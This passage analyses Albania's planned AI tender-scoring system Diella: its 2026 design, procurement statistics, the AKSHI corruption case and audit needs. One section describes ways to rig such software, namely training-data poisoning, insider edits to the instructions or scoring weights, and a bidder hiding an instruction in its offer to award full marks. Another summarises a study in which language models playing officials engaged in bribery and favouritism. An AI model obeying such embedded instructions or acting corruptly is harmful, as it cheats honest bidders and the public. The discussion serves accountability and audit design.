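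Rama's position changed most on who awards the contract. In 2025 he promised that Diella would pick the winner. Under the 2026 design, the commission picks it after receiving the software's advice. Suppose it accepts that advice and chooses the bid of €7.1 million. If commissions nearly always do this, the two plans will produce much the same awards, except that officials will have signed them. If commissions often overrule the software, a dishonest one can still favour a friend. A sensible rule would let the commission reject the advice but require it to publish its reasons.

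The company that bid €4.9 million could then appeal to the Public Procurement Commission, as it can today, and the system's record could show how its prices compared with the others. Better records would be useful to the commission. Spahiu (2026) examined its practice in *Comparative review of breaches of public procurement principles in Albania* and concluded that applying principles such as equal treatment, transparency and reasoned decisions remained "an evident challenge".

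Suppose the appeal fails and construction begins. The contract requires six centimetres of asphalt, but the builder lays four and bills for six. The 2026 design includes contract monitoring, so the system could compare invoices with the contract and detect a late delivery or a duplicate payment. It could detect the thin asphalt only if somebody drilled into the road, measured the sample and entered the true figure. If the inspector entered six, the system would find nothing wrong with the invoice.

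## Whether AI can keep tenders free of corruption

No AI has yet judged an Albanian tender, so nobody can measure whether AI makes tenders less corrupt. Figures that Rama presented in May 2026 show more competition for contracts in Albania than in the EU on average, but officials ran those tenders. Prosecutors are investigating the former managers of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, on suspicion of rigging the agency's own tenders. No scoring software would have caught some of the alleged acts, including a kidnapping.

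### What the number of bidders shows

Bribes are hard to count, so auditors often look at how many companies bid for a contract. A company that makes the only offer has no rival to undercut it, and others may have stayed away because they knew who would win. There can also be legitimate reasons for a single bid, for example when only one firm makes spare parts for a hospital's scanner.

Rama compared Albania's tenders with the EU's on three measures at his May press conference, according to the Media and Information Agency. Single-bid contracts made up 23.5% of the total in Albania and 32.3% in the EU. Albania's share was slightly higher than Sweden's (22.9%) and Germany's (22.6%), but well below those of a large group of member states (35.8% to 57.4%). Albanian tenders attracted 3.7 bidders on average, against 3.2 in the EU. In public works, 12% of Albania's procedures in 2025 had one bidder,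 against an EU average of 14%.

These are good results if the two sets of numbers measure the same thing, which is doubtful. Rama took at least some of the EU figures from a European Court of Auditors report covering the ten years up to 2021. The auditors used notices from Tenders Electronic Daily, which mostly lists larger contracts. Albania plans to publish all its notices there but doesn't yet, so its figures must come from somewhere else, and Rama didn't say whether they include small purchases.

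Even a perfect comparison of bidder numbers would be little help in detecting bribery, because rigged tenders can also raise Albania's average number of bidders. A company can ask two friendly firms to submit higher offers, so that the tender counts as having three bidders. An honest competitor can also bid and lose because someone has paid the evaluation commission.

Rama didn't credit Diella with these results. He thanked the Public Procurement Agency and the Central Purchasing Operator, which took over the ministries' tenders. If competition has improved, these two bodies are a more likely cause than Diella.

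### What the European assessments cover

In a speech marking thirty years of public procurement in Albania, Rama said SIGMA had ranked the country's procurement system first in the Western Balkans by a wide margin, according to the Albanian Government's text. SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the EU that assesses public administration in candidate countries, looks at the law, the institutions that apply it and how they run procedures. A high score suggests that honest officials can hold a fair tender in Albania, but it is weaker evidence about what dishonest officials do. The ranking also compares Albania only with its neighbours.

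The European Commission published its *Albania 2025 Report* on 4 November 2025, less than two months after Diella's appointment. Euronews Albania's *EU Report*, which appears to summarise it, describes significant improvements in transparency and the use of open procedures, but says the legal framework was still only partly in line with EU law. One problem was a provision that let central institutions negotiate international consultancy agreements in "areas of strategic interest". If an institution negotiates a contract instead of inviting bids, there are no bids for software to score.

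A month later, *Albania's EU Accession Sprint* (Nič and Xaviereff, 2025), published by the German Council on Foreign Relations, listed procurement among the key reforms that were "still pending". Any claim at that time that the AI minister had improved procurement would have been unfounded, because officials were still judging every bid. The paper also warned that the EU was not examining Albania's reforms closely enough. Rama takes the opposite view, saying that the Commission's assessors "leave their hearts at home when they sit at the table".

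Albania's formal results were better in 2026. According to *Detajet e Progres-Raportit të KE për Shqipërinë* (2026), the Commission's November report found that Albania had met the interim benchmarks for the "fundamentals", a group of subjects that includes the courts, basic rights and procurement. A candidate must meet these benchmarks before it can close any chapters, and Albania had closed four. But the Commission's July report on the rule of law found important challenges in the fight against corruption. BalkanWeb's *Zbardhet raporti/ Komisioni Europian ‘shuplakë’ Ramës* named the tax administration, infrastructure and public-private concessions among the problem areas.

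The Commission gives candidate countries credit for investigating and convicting powerful people. A case like AKSHI's can therefore help Albania's assessment by showing that prosecutors are independent, even though it is also evidence that corruption reached the agency responsible for the government's computers.

### The case against AKSHI's managers

On 16 December 2025, Tirana Times (2025) reported that the special prosecution office (SPAK) and the National Bureau of Investigation had carried out an operation against eight people. They included AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, whom a court had placed under house arrest. SPAK suspected both of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated tenders. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* names two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, as the group's alleged founders.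 Both had escaped arrest.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises allegations reported by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of steering contracts to the group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development.

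Some of the contractors made unusual profits. Agasi founded an IT company, EA Solution, in March 2023. In its first year it reported revenue of 242.4 million lek (over €2 million) and a pre-tax profit of 232.1 million, according to Gazeta Jon's *Ergys Agasi, ‘koordinatori’ me ndikim në majat e pushtetit* (2026). That left about 4% of revenue for staff, equipment and everything else. The company later became central to SPAK's investigation. It is hard to see how a company could keep such a margin if others were free to compete for the same work, though the margin doesn't prove a crime and some of the revenue may not have come from AKSHI.

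Police arrested Agasi on 26 August 2026 on the motorway near Durrës, after about eight months in hiding. On 21 September a court suspended the intelligence service's director, Vlora Hyseni, and placed her under house arrest on suspicion of helping Agasi while he was a fugitive. She denies the accusations. A former police official who was in the car with Agasi lost his appeal against detention in early December, as 24 Orë's *Gjykata e Lartë ‘vulos’ arrestin me burg për Uljan Shpatarakun* reported.

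Agasi disputes the case against him. His lawyer said after a hearing in late August that prosecutors had dropped the kidnapping charge and added one of passive corruption, or taking bribes (Portali Fiks' *GJKKO e la në burg, flet avokati i Ergys Agasit*). The lawyer said there was no evidence for the new charge, but the court kept Agasi in jail. Arben Ahmetaj, a former deputy prime minister, has called Agasi a "coordinator" between Rama's government and organised crime. Agasi and Rama both deny this. According to Gazeta Jon, Rama has not denied being personally close to Agasi but insists that Agasi had no authority to act in his name.

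No court has decided whether anyone is guilty. In January 2026 Koha carried a New York Times report that the two AKSHI officials had not been formally charged, and quoted Rama as saying "we have to wait and see". By August prosecutors had charged them but had not indicted anyone. On 17 November Karçanaj, by then the agency's former director, was still under investigation. According to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026), the High Court has replaced her house arrest with a requirement to report to the judicial police twice a month, and she may not leave the country.

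### Would automated scoring have stopped it?

Rama's argument is strongest for kickbacks. If officials sold high scores, software that scored every bid by fixed rules would have left them with nothing to sell. But under the 2026 design the evaluation commission still makes the decision, so bidders could still bribe its members.

Scoring software would not have protected the entrepreneur. If a competitor withdraws a bid out of fear, even perfect software can only rank the bids that remain. The review body never examines whether the award was fair if he withdraws an appeal. Competition figures could also look normal, because they would still include him as a bidder in a tender he had lost.

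Automated scoring also does not help when someone has rigged the specification, as with the asphalt plant in the road example. Software that applies the tender documents correctly will then reject every company except the favoured one.

AKSHI also runs Diella, and prosecutors allege that its two most senior managers were working with the people who wanted the contracts. Those people could have asked the managers to change the scoring system instead of the scores. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, which had no tenders to decide. The new state company, Albanian Digital Solutions, may bring in different people, but some of them will also need access to the system.

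AI might have been more useful for spotting the alleged scheme. A program that compared contracts could have flagged that one bidder had suddenly dropped a dozen appeals, or that a new supplier was keeping almost all its revenue as profit. Brazil's federal comptroller offers states and municipalities a similar tool, Alice, that identifies tenders with suspected irregularities. These tools are useful only if investigators follow up their warnings, even those that implicate a senior official. Albania has such investigators at SPAK, which works independently of the government.

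### Could someone rig the software?

Kayser-Bril argued in September 2025 that Diella could make corruption easier. An official who wants to steer a contract to a friend usually needs other people's help, and any of them might talk. If a program that nobody can inspect chooses the winner, a few insiders could alter its code or training data to favour a company without leaving a trace.

Poisoning means planting misleading examples in a model's training data. If the model learned from past awards, and one builder had won most of them by bribery, it might treat the features of that builder's bids as signs of quality. Diella runs on OpenAI's models, and AKSHI doesn't control how OpenAI trains them, so someone at the agency would find it easier to change the instructions, the reference prices or the weight of each criterion. Moving five points from price to quality could change the winner. A bidder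 could also try to influence the model by hiding an instruction to award full marks in the text of its offer.

Rama answers such doubts, including one he says Eric Schmidt raised with him in the New York Times, by pointing to the promised record of every step, which anyone could check by hand.

This partly answers Kayser-Bril's objection to a system that outsiders cannot audit. A complete record would make crude interference risky. If someone changed the model's weights the night before a deadline, the record would show it, unless that person could also edit the record.

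Small biases would be much harder to find by hand. Say the software gives one company 78 points for quality and its rival 76. An expert who rereads both offers might give each 77, and that wouldn't prove fraud, because two honest experts often differ by more. But if the software adds two points to the same company's score in every tender, that company will win most of the close ones. Someone would have to compare hundreds of tenders to see the pattern, and a losing bidder sees only its own.

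Besides the file on a tender, an outside auditor would need the code, the instructions and the exact version of the model, along with past bids, their scores and a log of every change, kept by someone other than the system's operator. A working copy of the system for experiments would be most useful. The auditor could submit identical bids under different company names, and if the scores differed consistently, the name must have affected them. The auditor should be free to publish the results without the government's permission.

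Rama has not offered an audit in his speeches about the system. The World Bank reviewed only the specifications, and nobody can audit the system until it exists. The contract or the procurement law could still require an audit. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a paper for the European Movement in Albania, Brojka (2026) concluded that the country's ambition had outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations it needs for accountable AI.

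### AI officials in simulated governments

Everything so far assumes that a person corrupts the software. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) asked whether AI models would break the rules by themselves if they held public office. They mention Diella as an example of governments starting to use AI in administration.

The study simulated governments of 21 to 28 institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament and a central bank. Each institution had its own goals and powers, and a language model played it by writing its actions as text. A "game master" program passed on messages and worked out the consequences, and was instructed not to introduce corruption itself. Of the three types of government, the "communist" one concentrated power in the executive, the "socialist" one had an elected parliament and a constitutional court, and the "federal" one separated its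 branches as the United States does. None was meant to represent a real country.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked 28,112 transcript segments for 14 kinds of abuse. Eight of these, including bribery, nepotism and collusion in procurement, counted as "core corruption". A simulation counted as corrupt if the judge found at least one sufficiently serious case with enough confidence. The table gives the share of simulations with core corruption. Most combinations had ten simulations each, while those with GPT-5 mini had 8 to 12.

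| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that, except for models that fail almost every time, the structure of the government matters more than the choice of model. Their results don't clearly support this. Under the socialist structure, the rate runs from zero for Claude to 80% for the 2B version of Qwen, a wider gap than between structures for any one model. The samples are also small. Claude's zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, and its 60% with a true rate from 26% to 88%.

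They also suggest that more capable models can overwhelm any structure, because corruption tended to rise with size among the four Qwen models. But all four are small, and the 4B model had a higher corruption rate than the 9B one. Claude and GPT-5 mini, which are more capable than any of them, had lower corruption rates in most cases.

The paper's counting method may exaggerate the problem. People who checked 200 segments agreed with 82% of the judge's findings of corruption, which is respectable. But one finding was enough to mark a whole simulation as corrupt, and each of the 180 simulations had roughly 156 segments. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean segment in 200, more than half of the clean simulations would count as corrupt. Some of the paper's examples of corruption also describe events in the story, such as smugglers bribing transport officers, where it isn't clear that an AI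 official did anything wrong.

The percentages can't predict how often Diella would favour a bidder, because a program that ranks offers for a school doesn't negotiate with twenty other institutions or have money to send them. But the experiment does weaken Rama's inference that an AI won't be corrupt because it has no cousins and doesn't need a job. The same was true of these models, and some still seem to have engaged in bribery and favouritism in the text they produced, probably because they learned from human writing about how officials behave.

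The paper's most useful recommendation is to test such systems under realistic conditions before giving them authority. Albania could do this by running old tenders through the new software, including the AKSHI contracts that SPAK considers rigged, using only the documents that officials had at the time. If the software picked the same winners for the suspect contracts and raised no warning, the government would have reason to doubt it before using it on a real contract.
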